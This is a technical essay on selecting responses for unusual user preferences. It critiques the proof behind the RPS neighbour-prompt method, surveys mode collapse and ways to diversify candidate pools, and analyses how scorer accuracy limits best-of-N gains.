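Suppose a user at 45° asks for a summary of *Romeo and Juliet*. The available neighbours are at 15°, 25°, 35°, 55°, 65° and 75°. The four in the middle are the closest to the target, and the two at the ends tie for fifth place. Say that 15° gets it. The generator then writes five summaries, and the scorer rates them as follows (the scores are invented):

| Vector in the prompt | Weights in the prompt | Helpfulness | Verbosity | Score on its own vector | Target score |
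|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 97, 26 | 88 | 34 | 93.8 | 86.3 |
| 25° | 91, 42 | 80 | 48 | 92.8 | 90.5 |
| 35° | 82, 57 | 72 | 60 | 93.4 | 93.3 |
| 55° | 57, 82 | 60 | 66 | 88.5 | 89.1 |
| 65° | 42, 91 | 46 | 74 | 86.5 | 84.9 |

RPS returns the summary from the 35° prompt, which has the highest target score. The 15° summary does best on its own vector, but it is too brief for this user and ranks fourth on the target. Its score falls by 7.5 points when the weights change from 15° to 45°. The 35° summary loses only 0.1, partly because its vector is closer to the target and partly because its two attribute scores are more even.

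### The theorem and its proof

Mao and colleagues prove that RPS has a higher expected target score than best-of-N with the same number of candidates, given two assumptions. Three quantities are needed to state them:

- The *own score* $S_i = v_i \cdot r(x, y_i)$ rates a neighbour's response on the neighbour's vector.
- The target score $T_i = v_t \cdot r(x, y_i)$ rates the same response on the target vector.
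- The *baseline score* $B$ is the target score of a response to the target prompt, which is what best-of-N draws.

The *better-neighbour* assumption is that a neighbour's responses score higher on the neighbour's vector than the target prompt's responses do on the target vector, so $S_i$ tends to exceed $B$. The rationale is that the model had more training in the neighbour's region of preferences. Mao and colleagues first state the assumption for averages, as $\mathbb{E}[S_i] > \mathbb{E}[B]$.

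When the method keeps only the best of several responses, a neighbour's prompt can have a higher average score than the target prompt and still produce a worse final response. Suppose every response to the neighbour's prompt scores 85, while a response to the target prompt scores 70 or 95 with equal probability. The neighbour's prompt has the higher average, 85 against 82.5. But five responses to the target prompt almost always include a 95, so the best of them has an expected score of 94.2.

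The appendix therefore uses a stronger version. At every threshold $t$, the neighbour's responses must be at least as likely to reach it:

$$P(S_i \ge t) \ge P(B \ge t)$$

with a strict inequality for at least one neighbour and threshold. Statisticians call this *first-order stochastic dominance*.

The other assumption, *local consistency*, is that a small change in the vector causes only a small change in the score. If $\alpha_i$ is the angle between the neighbour and the target, then for some constant $L$

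$$|T_i - S_i| \le L\,\alpha_i$$

The theorem states that, under these assumptions,

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(T_1, \dots, T_k)] > \mathbb{E}[\max(B_1, \dots, B_k)]$$

The proof goes as follows:

1. Let $F_i(t)$ be the probability that $T_i$ is at most $t$, and $F_B(t)$ the same for $B$. If the neighbour's responses dominate, then $F_i(t) \le F_B(t)$ for every $t$.
2. The best of $k$ candidates is at most $t$ only if all of them are. The draws are independent, so the probabilities multiply, and $F_1(t) \times \dots \times F_k(t) \le F_B(t)^k$.
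3. The best RPS candidate is therefore at least as likely as the best baseline candidate to exceed any threshold, which gives it the higher expected score.

Suppose each neighbour's response has a 40% chance of reaching a score of 90 and each baseline response has a 30% chance. With five candidates, the probability that at least one reaches 90 is $1 - 0.6^5$, or 92%, for RPS and $1 - 0.7^5$, or 83%, for best-of-5.

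Steps 2 and 3 are sound, but step 1 uses dominance for the *target* scores $T_i$, and the better-neighbour assumption gives dominance only for the *own* scores $S_i$. Step 1 therefore needs local consistency to derive the former from the latter, and local consistency is too weak for this.

### A counterexample

In the abstract of the version at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, Mao and colleagues describe the two conditions as mild. Local consistency certainly is, because it holds for any scorer whose outputs have a limit. If the list of attribute scores never has a length greater than $R$, then

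$$|T_i - S_i| \le 2R \sin(\alpha_i/2)$$

With two scores that each range from 0 to 100, $R$ is about 141, so at 30° the bound allows a difference of about 73 points. So even if a neighbour satisfies the assumption, its responses can lose most of their value on the target.

Consider a target at 45°, with weights (0.707, 0.707), and a neighbour at 15°, with weights (0.966, 0.259). Suppose the model writes responses with helpfulness 60 and verbosity 60 for the target's prompt, and responses with helpfulness 90 and verbosity 20 for the neighbour's prompt.

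| Response | Score on the 15° vector | Score on the 45° vector |
|---|---|---|
| From the target prompt (60, 60) | not needed | 84.9 |
| From the neighbour's prompt (90, 20) | 92.1 | 77.8 |

The neighbour's own score is 92.1, above the baseline of 84.9, so the better-neighbour assumption holds. Its own score and target score differ by 14.3 points, well under 73, so local consistency also holds. But its target score is 7.1 points below the baseline. If RPS drew five candidates from neighbours like this one, it would return a worse response than a single draw from the target prompt. The appendix's version of the theorem replaces "higher" with "at least as high" unless a further condition holds, but the counterexample refutes that version too.

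The proof would work if the neighbour's lead were larger than the most that a change of vector can cost. For every threshold $t$, this requires

$$P(S_i \ge t + L\alpha_i) \ge P(B \ge t)$$

With the 73-point bound, the neighbour in the example would need to score at least 158 on its own preference vector. Even a response with 100 for both attributes scores only 122.5 on the 15° vector, so no neighbour could meet this condition.

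The bound is looser than it has to be, because its worst case involves a negative attribute score. When a response with helpfulness $h$ and verbosity $w$ moves from the 15° vector to the 45° vector, its score falls by

$$0.259\,h - 0.448\,w$$

If both scores lie between 0 and 100, the fall is at most 26 points, which occurs when a response scores 100 for helpfulness and 0 for verbosity. A lead of 26 points would therefore be enough for this pair of vectors. Such a lead is possible but hard for a model to achieve, and the neighbour in the counterexample leads by only 7 points.

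Another problem with the better-neighbour assumption is that it compares scores on different vectors. Wang's model card for the reward model includes a response with helpfulness 69.0 and verbosity 35.9, which scores 75.9 on the 15° vector and 74.1 on the 45° vector. If a model ignored the weights and always wrote this response, RPS and best-of-5 would return identical text. The assumption would still hold for a 45° target and a 15° neighbour, even though the model is no better at one preference than the other.

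A simple repair is to assume directly that the neighbours' responses have better target scores. The proof then works without local consistency. But this assumption is very close to what the theorem was supposed to show, and only measurement can show whether it holds for a given model.

### Which neighbours RPS chooses

Mao and colleagues initially make the better-neighbour assumption only for vectors closer than the target to the mean of the training preferences. The algorithm does not apply this restriction. It ranks vectors by their distance from the target, regardless of whether they are nearer to the training data than the target or farther away.

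Wang and colleagues trained the DPA model on vectors from −45° to 0°. The neighbours of a 45° target lie between 15° and 75°, so they are all outside the training range, and half of the neighbourhood is further from it than the target is. In the model card, Wang also suggests a helpfulness weight of at least 71, which corresponds to about 45°. The prompts for the 55° and 65° neighbours in the worked example use lower weights, 57 and 42.

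If the neighbours spread evenly on both sides of the target, their average distance from the training mean equals the target's. This applies to all eight targets that Mao and colleagues tested, from 10° to 45°. RPS therefore does not, on average, move the generator toward familiar preferences. If the model gets steadily worse with distance from its training data, the neighbours closer to that data satisfy the better-neighbour assumption, but the model does worse on the farther ones than on the target itself.

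The balance may be worse for the lowest targets. Mao and colleagues describe the prompt weights as integers from 0 to 100, which would rule out negative weights on verbosity. The neighbours of a 10° target would then lie between 0° and 40°, with three quarters of that range above 10°.

An algorithm that followed the theory more closely would choose only near-side vectors and would also have to set their distance from the target. With a target at 45°, responses generated for a neighbour at 35° can lose at most 11 points when scored for the target, but that neighbour is only 10° closer to the training data. A neighbour at 15° is 30° closer, but its responses can lose up to 26 points. The best distance depends on how quickly the model's responses improve as the neighbour gets closer to the training data, which differs for every model and can only be found by trying several angles.

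With more attributes, there are more directions in which a neighbour can lie. Mao and colleagues describe a way to keep the number manageable. Choose vectors $u_1, u_2, \dots$ at right angles to the target and to one another, and take a small step of angle $\varepsilon$ in both directions along each:

$$v_i^{\pm} = \cos(\varepsilon)\, v_t \pm \sin(\varepsilon)\, u_i$$

For $d$ attributes this gives $2(d-1)$ neighbours, which is two for helpfulness and verbosity and 18 for all ten outputs of DPA's reward model. The number grows linearly with $d$, but 18 generations per query is already far more than five. In each pair, if one neighbour moves toward the training data, the other generally moves away from it. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the construction is purely geometric and does not guarantee better neighbours.

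The pseudocode also doesn't specify how to generate the neighbouring vectors or how far apart they should be. It only keeps the $k$ closest of those available. If they were 1° apart, the five closest to a 45° target would all lie within 3° of it, so the maximum angle would make no difference and RPS would be almost the same as best-of-5. But Mao and colleagues write that they *sample* five vectors from the neighbourhood, and their win rates changed when they varied the maximum angle, which suggests that the vectors were more spread out. The pseudocode doesn't exclude the target vector either, and if that vector were available, it would always be among the $k$ closest. These choices determine how much RPS differs from best-of-N, so anyone reproducing it would need to look for the sampling rule in the code, for which Mao and colleagues give an address.

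### The check on local consistency

Mao and colleagues support local consistency with a measurement on HelpSteer2. For each scored response, they rotated the vector in its prompt by 5° or 10° and recalculated the weighted score from the same attribute scores. They then measured the correlation between the old and new scores.

| Model | Correlation at 5° | Correlation at 10° | Extrapolation to 30° |
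|---|---|---|---|
| DPA | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| DPO (Zephyr) | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| SFT (Mistral-Instruct) | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.68 |

Mao and colleagues conclude that the scores stay very similar over the angles that RPS uses. But RPS uses angles of up to 30°, and they only measured up to 10°. The last column is a rough estimate of what they would have found at 30°. When a vector turns by an angle $\Delta$, the new score is

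$$\cos(\Delta) \times \text{old score} + \sin(\Delta) \times \text{right-angle score}$$

where the right-angle score is the response's score on a vector at 90° to the old one. If the right-angle score varies $q$ times as much as the old score, and the two are uncorrelated, the correlation between the old and new scores is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + q^2 \tan^2 \Delta}}$$

The figures at 10° imply values of $q$ between about 1.7 and 2.2. These values also reproduce the figures at 5°, so the formula fits the available data. The published correlations have only two decimal places, so the estimates at 30° could be considerably off. Still, correlations of 0.6 or 0.7 would make a response's own score a mediocre predictor of its target score for the most distant neighbours.

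A high correlation would not guarantee that RPS beats best-of-5, because constant shifts don't affect correlation. If every response lost exactly 14 points when moved to the target vector, the correlation would be 1, but RPS could still do worse than best-of-5. It does so in the counterexample, where the loss is 14.3 points. The theorem depends more on the average loss than on the correlation.

The check may also have used the wrong scores, if Mao and colleagues did read UltraFeedback's overall score as verbosity. The correlations would then measure how helpfulness trades off against overall quality, and the correlations for verbosity may be quite different.

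None of this affects step 3 of the algorithm, because RPS scores every candidate on the target vector before choosing and never uses a candidate's score on the vector that generated it. If a neighbour's responses score badly on the target, RPS doesn't choose them and those draws are wasted. In the worked example, RPS would have returned the same summary without the 15° and 65° prompts.

### A higher average or a wider spread

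Mao and colleagues report that RPS beats best-of-5 in most of their comparisons. They take this as support for the better-neighbour assumption, but RPS could also win if its candidates were worse on average, because it returns only the best of the five and so benefits from a more varied pool.

Suppose target scores for responses to the target prompt follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those for responses to the neighbours' prompts follow one with mean −0.2 and standard deviation 1.5. The expected highest score among five responses is then 1.16 for the target prompt and 1.54 for the neighbours' prompts. RPS therefore has the higher expected best score, even though its average candidate scores lower.

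In general, the expected best of $k$ draws from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ is

$$\mu + \sigma\, m_k$$

where $m_k$ is the expected best of $k$ draws from the standard normal distribution. It is 0 for one draw, 0.56 for two, 0.85 for three and 1.16 for five. Spread is worth nothing with a single candidate and more with each additional one.

RPS plausibly has a wider spread. Its five prompts specify different balances of helpfulness and verbosity, so the responses should differ more than five responses to one prompt. RPS also draws exactly one response for each vector, so every balance is represented in the pool. However, a standard deviation of 1.5 is generous. If the responses to any single prompt have a standard deviation of 1, the average scores of the different prompts would need a standard deviation of about 1.1 for the total to reach 1.5. The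 variation between prompts would then be slightly larger than the random variation within one.

Neighbouring prompts will probably lower the average target score. If a model followed every vector perfectly, the target prompt would give the highest average, because it tells the model to maximise that score. Any advantage for RPS would then have to come from the spread of scores. Neighbouring prompts can raise the average only if the model follows the target prompt so badly that requesting something else serves the user better. That may well happen with out-of-distribution preferences, but it would need to be demonstrated.

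The two explanations predict different results for smaller pools. The table gives the expected advantage of RPS over best-of-N, in standard deviations of the baseline scores. In the middle column, the scores of the neighbours' responses have a mean of 0.38 and the same spread as the baseline. In the last column, they have the lower mean and wider spread from the example above.

| Candidates | Higher average | Wider spread |
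|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.38 | −0.20 |
| 2 | +0.38 | +0.08 |
| 3 | +0.38 | +0.22 |
| 5 | +0.38 | +0.38 |

With five candidates, the number in the main experiments, the advantages are equal. With one candidate, they have opposite signs.

The middle column also contradicts Mao and colleagues' corollary that the advantage of RPS grows with the number of candidates. They argue that each extra draw comes from a better distribution and so adds more to the RPS pool than to the baseline pool. They overlook that the best candidate so far is also better in the RPS pool, and therefore harder to beat. When the neighbours are better by a constant amount, the two effects cancel. The advantage can even shrink if both kinds of prompt can produce a perfect response, because with enough draws both methods will find one.

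Their win rates rise overall between three and five candidates, which fits the wider-spread explanation slightly better. This is weak evidence, since a win rate measures how often RPS is ahead, not by how much. Changing $k$ may also change which vectors are in the neighbourhood.

The most direct test is to compare the average target score of all the candidates in each pool, before any selection. A higher average for the RPS pool would support the idea that neighbouring prompts produce better responses. An equal or lower average, together with a larger standard deviation among candidates for the same prompt, would suggest that spread is the explanation. Mao and colleagues had to score every candidate to pick the winners, so the test needs no new generations if they kept the scores. They report win rates between the selected responses, which combine both effects. The HelpSteer2 set has 518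 prompts, so each method produces 2,590 candidates per target. If the scores vary as much as in the example, the standard error of the difference between the two averages would be about 0.035, and a drop of 0.2 would be easy to detect.

Sorting the RPS candidates by the angle in their prompt would reveal more about how RPS works. If the model's familiarity with the preference matters most, then for the DPA model and a 45° target, responses to the 35° prompt should have a higher average target score than responses to the 45° prompt, and responses to the 55° prompt a lower one. If the model follows its prompts well and RPS works by spreading out the candidates, the average should be highest at 45° and fall on either side.

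The answer would change how to use the method. If near-side prompts raise the average, a system could send one of them and skip selection, generating a fifth as many responses. It could also replace the far-side draws with more near-side ones. If the benefit comes from spread, neighbouring preference vectors are just one source of variety, and a fair comparison would give best-of-5 some variety too. One way is to raise the sampling temperature, which makes the model's choice of tokens more random, until the target scores in the two pools vary equally.

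## Other ways to get varied candidates

RPS varies its candidates by changing the weights in the prompt. A system can also raise the sampling temperature, reword the request, ask for several answers at once, put example responses in the prompt, or have the model revise its drafts.

All of these methods work around a tuned model's tendency to repeat itself when it answers one prompt several times. Selection gains nothing from responses that are nearly the same. If target scores are normally distributed, halving their spread reduces the expected gain from choosing the best of five candidates to about what choosing the best of two would give at the original spread.

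### Why a tuned model repeats itself

Researchers call this narrowing *mode collapse*: after tuning, a model gives a few typical responses far more often than the alternatives. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace part of it to the annotators. People tend to like familiar text that is easy to read, so a reward model fitted to their choices gives predictable text a bonus:

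$$r(x,y) = m(y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $m(y)$ is the response's actual merit, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before preference tuning, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. RLHF trades reward against drift from that earlier model. If $\beta$ is the weight on drift, the best possible tuned model satisfies

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{m(y)/\beta}$$

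For responses of equal merit, the last factor is the same, and an exponent above 1 makes the likeliest responses likelier still.

Suppose a model can answer a question in three equally good styles, which it used 50%, 30% and 20% of the time before tuning. With an exponent of 3, these shares become 78%, 17% and 5%. The chance that a pool of five responses contains the rarest style falls from 67% to 23%.

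To look for the bonus in real ratings, Zhang, Yu and colleagues compared 6,874 pairs of HelpSteer responses with matching correctness ratings. Raters tended to find the more predictable response more helpful, and the estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on the base model used to measure predictability. However, predictable text may also be better organised, which raters would have good reason to reward even when correctness is equal. The estimate also uses the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. The result therefore supports a positive $\alpha$ but doesn't establish the exponent's value.

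Particular training examples can also narrow the range of candidates. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one model's recurring stories about Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

### How similar the responses are

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai et al., 2025) tested language models on 100 open-ended queries from real chatbot users, sampling 50 responses per query from each model. The researchers converted each response to an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured the cosine similarity between pairs, which is 1 for identical texts. Across 25 prominent models, the average similarity among a model's 50 responses to a query exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases, whereas random pairs from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Different models also gave similar answers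 to the same query, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82, so drawing each candidate from a different model may add less variety than hoped.

Random pairs are a weak comparison, because any two answers to the same question share a topic and much of their vocabulary. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reanalysed responses from the original study. Pairs that answered the same query with different ideas already had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues reported that 61% of same-query pairs exceeded 0.8 under a sampling method meant to increase variety. The repetition is real, but a similarity of 0.8 doesn't show that two responses share an idea.

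Labelling the ideas directly avoids this problem. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and used a language model to label what each response compared time to. Of the 617 responses that used a single metaphor, 85% compared time to a river. If each candidate had an 85% chance of using that metaphor, all five would use it in about 45% of pools. Time was among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, so most requests should produce more varied candidates.

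These figures don't measure the spread of target scores. Two river metaphors can differ greatly in length, so a pool that looks repetitive might still offer plenty of choice to a user who cares about verbosity.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) is more relevant to a user with an unusual preference. Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries, who each chose among four responses to 20 everyday prompts. Three of the responses were hand-curated, two to express opposite values and one to be balanced. They used two scales from research on the World Values Survey, one from traditional to secular-rational values and the other from survival (economic and physical security) to self-expression (individual autonomy). In every country, people's choices spread over all four combinations of these values. The English responses of 21 models were almost all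 secular and self-expressive, a combination that accounted for only 41% of the human scores.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues then drew sets of four responses from each model at temperature 1 and used GPT-4o to check whether any response in a set reflected a given value. On average, 15% of the sets included a traditional response and 30% included a survival response. For a user who wanted a traditional answer, even a perfect scorer would have found nothing suitable in about 85% of the sets.

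Similar candidates also make a preference hard to learn. In a further experiment, the judge picked whichever response better expressed a chosen value, and the picks became training data for two Llama models. After fine-tuning on independently sampled responses, the models beat their original versions only about half the time. Their win rates rose to around 70–90% when a single model had written each set of candidates together, under instructions to represent diverse values. Writing candidates together worked much better than sampling independently from 21 models. The same judge chose the training responses and scored the results, so the win rates measure how well a model learned the judge's idea of each value. Still, anyone who trains a scorer on a user's comparisons needs responses that differ in the way the user cares about. Zhang, Milli and colleagues used jointly written candidates to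 collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 human comparisons.

### Temperature and reworded prompts

Raising the temperature is the easiest way to add variety. At temperature $T$, the system replaces each token's probability $p$ with $p^{1/T}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. For example, at a temperature of 2, probabilities of 90% and 10% become 75% and 25%.

Raising the temperature also makes unsuitable tokens more likely. Suppose the vocabulary includes 50,000 of them, each with a probability of one in 100 million. Together they account for 0.05% of draws at a temperature of 1 and about 80% at a temperature of 2. Samplers therefore exclude unlikely tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, and min-p sampling drops any token whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's.

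With these cutoffs in place, a higher temperature does not seem to add much. Jiang and colleagues tried min-p at a temperature of 2 and found that 81% of pairs still had a similarity above 0.7. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that this result is weak evidence about other methods, because min-p showed no advantage in diversity in its inventors' own human evaluations. More tellingly, Zhang, Milli and colleagues tried temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1 and found no steady increase in the range of values expressed, which is possible because more random wording can still express the same outlook.

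Rewording the prompt can make responses more varied. Schaeffer and colleagues tested five rewordings of their metaphor request, including one that told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. They measured variety by *effective rank*, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which the embeddings vary. The poet prompt raised the average effective rank within a model from 17.4 to 28.9. The strongest rewordings also reduced the share of responses using the most common idea from 48% to about 35%, counting only responses that the labelling model could classify.

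The gain in distinct ideas was less clear. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to 4.0, but the increase was not statistically significant, and the share of responses the labelling model could not classify roughly doubled. Schaeffer and colleagues did not test whether quality declined, so some of the extra variety could come from worse responses.

The rewordings also changed response length, with medians ranging from 0.74 to 3.01 times the original. A system that used a different rewording for each draw would therefore offer both short and long candidates, which could help a user with a strong preference about verbosity. Someone has to write the rewordings, but String Seed of Thought, one of the alternatives listed in *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), automates the variation by adding random strings.

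### Several answers from one prompt

Independently sampled responses repeat one another because the model writes each without access to the others. If one prompt asks for several responses, the model can make each one different from the ones before it. Zhang, Milli and colleagues instructed the model to generate four responses representing diverse values. This raised the share of sets with a traditional response from 15% to 60%, and with a survival response from 30% to 53%, although the instruction named neither value. But 40% of the sets still had no traditional response, so a system that knows the user's preference should probably state it in the prompt.

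*Verbalized sampling*, the method that Zhang, Yu and colleagues propose, also asks for probabilities. Used with selection, it would work as follows:

1. Ask the model for five responses, each with its estimated probability. The prompt can ask for random draws from the full range of responses, or only for ones with a probability below 0.10.
2. Separate the output into candidates, and repeat the request if the pool should be larger.
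3. Score every candidate against the target preference and return the best.

The reasoning follows from mode collapse. The most typical reply to a request for a joke is the most typical joke, while the most typical reply to a request for a range of jokes is a varied set. In creative writing tests, verbalized sampling raised embedding diversity to between 1.6 and 2.1 times that of direct prompting. Zhang, Yu and colleagues also asked people to rate pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

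| What the prompt asks for | Jokes | Stories | Poems |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 1.83 | 2.74 | 1.90 |
| A list of answers | 2.93 | 2.76 | 2.07 |
| A list with probabilities | 3.01 | 3.06 | 2.39 |

Asking for a list produced nearly all of the gain for jokes, but it made almost no difference for stories until the prompt also asked for probabilities.

*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found less benefit on simple questions with many valid answers. When GPT-4o gave up to 20 answers, it covered 67% of the valid ones if the user's message asked for a plain list and 62% if it also asked for probabilities. With the request in the system prompt, where verbalized sampling originally put it, coverage was 55% without probabilities and 56% with them. Placement mattered more than the probabilities, so it makes sense to try a plain list first.

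The scorer decides which candidate to return, so the probabilities help only if asking for them changes what the model writes. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) seems to give another reason to leave the choice to a separate scorer. One of the study's corrective prompts states that the model chose the digit 3 in 94.5% of 200 runs, far from the distribution it was supposed to follow.

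A joint request requires fewer calls but doesn't necessarily generate less text. Five full-length answers contain about as many tokens in one call as in five. In a single call the model must write them in sequence, so the user waits about five times as long as for parallel draws. Zhang, Yu and colleagues also found that quality fell when they asked for too many answers at once, so they collected 30 responses in six calls of five. Even with five, smaller models lost more quality than larger ones. Lower quality may also reduce the average target score and cancel the benefit of a wider spread.

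### What tuning removes and what a prompt recovers

A prompt can restore variety only if the tuned model is still capable of it. Zhang, Yu and colleagues tested this on poems with Tulu-3, a family of open models with a public checkpoint for each stage of training. They measured diversity as 100% minus the average similarity between responses. With direct prompting, diversity fell from 45.4% in the base model to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after DPO. With verbalized sampling, it stayed near 30% at every stage, about two thirds of the base model's level.

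A score of 30% means an average similarity of 0.70, compared with 0.89 for direct prompting after DPO. Schaeffer and colleagues, who used the same embedding model, found a similarity of about 0.70 between responses with different ideas. The tasks differ, but the similar values suggest that verbalized sampling produced different poems and not just paraphrases of one. The two-thirds figure is harder to interpret because a base model has not learned to follow instructions, so some of its variety may come from going off topic.

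Researchers disagree about which training stage reduces diversity most. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites a study by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. In the Tulu-3 results, supervised fine-tuning removed 24.6 points of diversity and DPO removed 10. For someone who samples from a finished model, the stage responsible matters less than how much diversity a prompt can recover.

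Example responses can also recover some of the range. In one test, Zhang, Milli and colleagues put ten prompts with the judge's chosen responses into the context, without changing the model's weights. Examples chosen from independent samples had little effect, but those chosen from jointly written sets steered the model better. The model could evidently express the less common values once the examples showed them clearly.

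### Examples chosen for the preference

Lei, Hsu and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Better-N*, use examples to raise response coverage before selection. The method has four steps:

1. Retrieve high-reward examples that are relevant to the query and the task.
2. Have the generator rewrite them in the format and style of the task.
3. Put the rewritten examples in the prompt and draw $N$ responses.
4. Return the response that the scorer rates highest.

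Lei and colleagues report that the method outperforms ordinary prompting at the same $N$ and needs fewer candidates to reach a given level of performance. They tested it on safety and mathematics, where most users want the same thing from a response, so the size of any benefit for an unusual preference is unknown.

To adapt the method, the system would rank its stored examples by target score. This is easy for a new weighting, because the system can apply the new weights to existing ratings, such as HelpSteer's, and add them up. A new attribute, such as the absence of idioms, would need new ratings or examples from the user. The rewriting step is also risky when the preference concerns style. If a user likes terse answers, terse examples may lose their terseness when the generator rewrites them in its usual manner.

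RAG-Pref, from *Leveraging RAG for Training-Free Alignment of LLMs*, uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which looks up relevant text and adds it to the prompt. *Training-Free Refusal of MCP Exploits via Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes the algorithm, which keeps separate collections of preferred and dispreferred responses, retrieves examples from both for each prompt, and instructs the model to follow the preferred ones and avoid the others.

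Contrasting examples can make an unusual preference clearer. If someone learning English supplies a single idiom-free answer as an example, the model might copy its short sentences or cheerful tone. Adding an idiomatic version of the same answer, marked as dispreferred, shows which difference matters. The main tests of RAG-Pref measured whether models refuse harmful requests, a much simpler preference than most. Its developers also report large gains on general preference tasks without much extra computation.

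Both methods allow parallel draws, and the examples lengthen the prompt without increasing the number of responses. The examples may improve the pool but make it less varied, because every response imitates the same ones. Giving each draw a different set of examples would reduce this loss of variety.

### Revising drafts toward the preference

The approaches so far depend on the generator writing a suitable response in one attempt. *Test-Time Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a loop that improves responses over several attempts:

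1. Score the existing responses with a reward model, and pick a good one and a poor one.
2. Have the language model compare the two and describe their strengths and weaknesses.
3. Have it turn this comparison into instructions for improvement.
4. Generate new responses from the instructions, score them and add them to the collection.
5. Repeat up to a fixed number of rounds.

The paper calls the comparison a "textual loss" and the instructions a "textual gradient", after the quantities that guide ordinary training, but the model's weights never change. *Textual Self-attention Network* (2025) presents a method of the same kind.

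For an out-of-distribution preference, the reward in step 1 should be the target score. The model still has to infer why one response scored higher. If that response is shorter and also happens to open with a question, the instructions may be to ask more questions. Describing the preference in step 2 should make this mistake less likely.

Revision is slow because each step has to wait for the one before it. Suppose the system starts with five drafts and runs two rounds, each with one comparison, one set of instructions and five new responses. That makes 19 generations in seven stages, since each group of five can be generated in parallel. At the 16.8 seconds per response that Mao and colleagues measured, the user would wait about two minutes. A fair test would compare the result with the best of 19 ordinary samples, which use a similar amount of generation and can all run at once.

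The extra time is easiest to justify when a model rarely writes suitable responses but can easily revise a draft into one. For example, it may almost never write a page without idioms but still be able to remove them easily from a page it has already written.

### Matching the method to the preference

All of these methods need a scorer to make the final choice. They differ in what else they need and in which preferences they suit:

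| Method | Extra input | Parallel draws | New weighting | New attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher temperature | None | Yes | Only by chance | Only by chance |
| Reworded prompts | A set of wordings | Yes | If the wordings shift the attributes | If a wording mentions it |
| Several answers per prompt | Ideally, how they should differ | Only between calls | If the answers vary in the right way | If the prompt mentions it |
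| Retrieved examples | A library or the user's own examples | Yes | Yes, by ranking the library again | If the examples show it |
| Revision | Ideally, a description of the preference | Only within a round | Yes | If the scorer can judge it |

Suppose the English learner asks how to prepare for a job interview. Here are invented first sentences from pools of three:

| Method | Candidates | Without idioms |
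|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | "Do your homework on the company." / "Do your homework and put your best foot forward." / "Do your homework so you can think on your feet." | 0 |
| Three answers with probabilities | "Do your homework on the company." / "Practise your answers aloud with a friend." / "Keep a cool head and ask questions too." | 1 |
| Retrieved plain-English examples | "Read about the company." / "Read the company's website and write down two questions." / "Read the job description carefully." | 3 |

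Asking for three answers gives the most varied advice, but only one of the answers suits the learner. Retrieved examples produce a pool almost as repetitive as repeated sampling does, but every candidate is suitable. A measure of embedding diversity would probably rank asking for three answers above retrieving examples, which is the wrong order for this learner. The two methods also combine well, since a prompt can contain plain-English examples and ask for three different answers. Revision could start from the repeated samples and change "Do your homework on the company" to "Read about the company".

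Adding "avoid idioms" to the prompt and drawing responses as usual is worth trying first. The more elaborate methods are useful if the model doesn't follow that instruction reliably, or if the user can recognise a good answer but can't describe what makes it good.

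## Scoring candidates against the target preference

A varied pool helps only if the scorer can identify the candidate the user would like. The scorer can be a multi-attribute reward model with new weights, a model fitted to some of the user's own choices, or a language-model judge that reads a description of the preference. All of them make mistakes, and those mistakes do more harm with some unusual preferences.

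### How scoring errors limit selection

Let $\rho$ be the correlation, among candidates for one prompt, between the scorer's ratings and how much the user likes each response. If both follow a normal distribution, choosing the top-rated of $k$ candidates improves on a single draw by an average of

$$\rho\,\sigma\,m_k$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the user's liking and $m_k$ is again the expected best of $k$ standard normal draws. A perfect scorer therefore gains 1.16 standard deviations from five candidates. A scorer with a correlation of 0.3 gains only 0.35, which is less than a perfect scorer would gain from two candidates.

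Studies usually report *pairwise accuracy*, which is how often the scorer gives the higher rating to the response that the user prefers. Under the same assumptions, pairwise accuracy equals $\tfrac{1}{2} + \arcsin(\rho)/\pi$, so we can translate one measure into the other:

| Pairwise accuracy | Correlation | Gain from five candidates (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| 70% | 0.59 | 0.68 |
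| 76% | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| 85% | 0.89 | 1.04 |
| 95% | 0.99 | 1.15 |

A scorer's benchmark accuracy is only a rough guide to the gain from using it to select responses. Benchmarks often use pairs of responses that differ more than two ordinary samples would, which makes the pairs easier to rank. People are also inconsistent, so even a perfect model of someone's tastes would fail to predict some of their choices. In large pools, over-optimisation can reduce the gain further.

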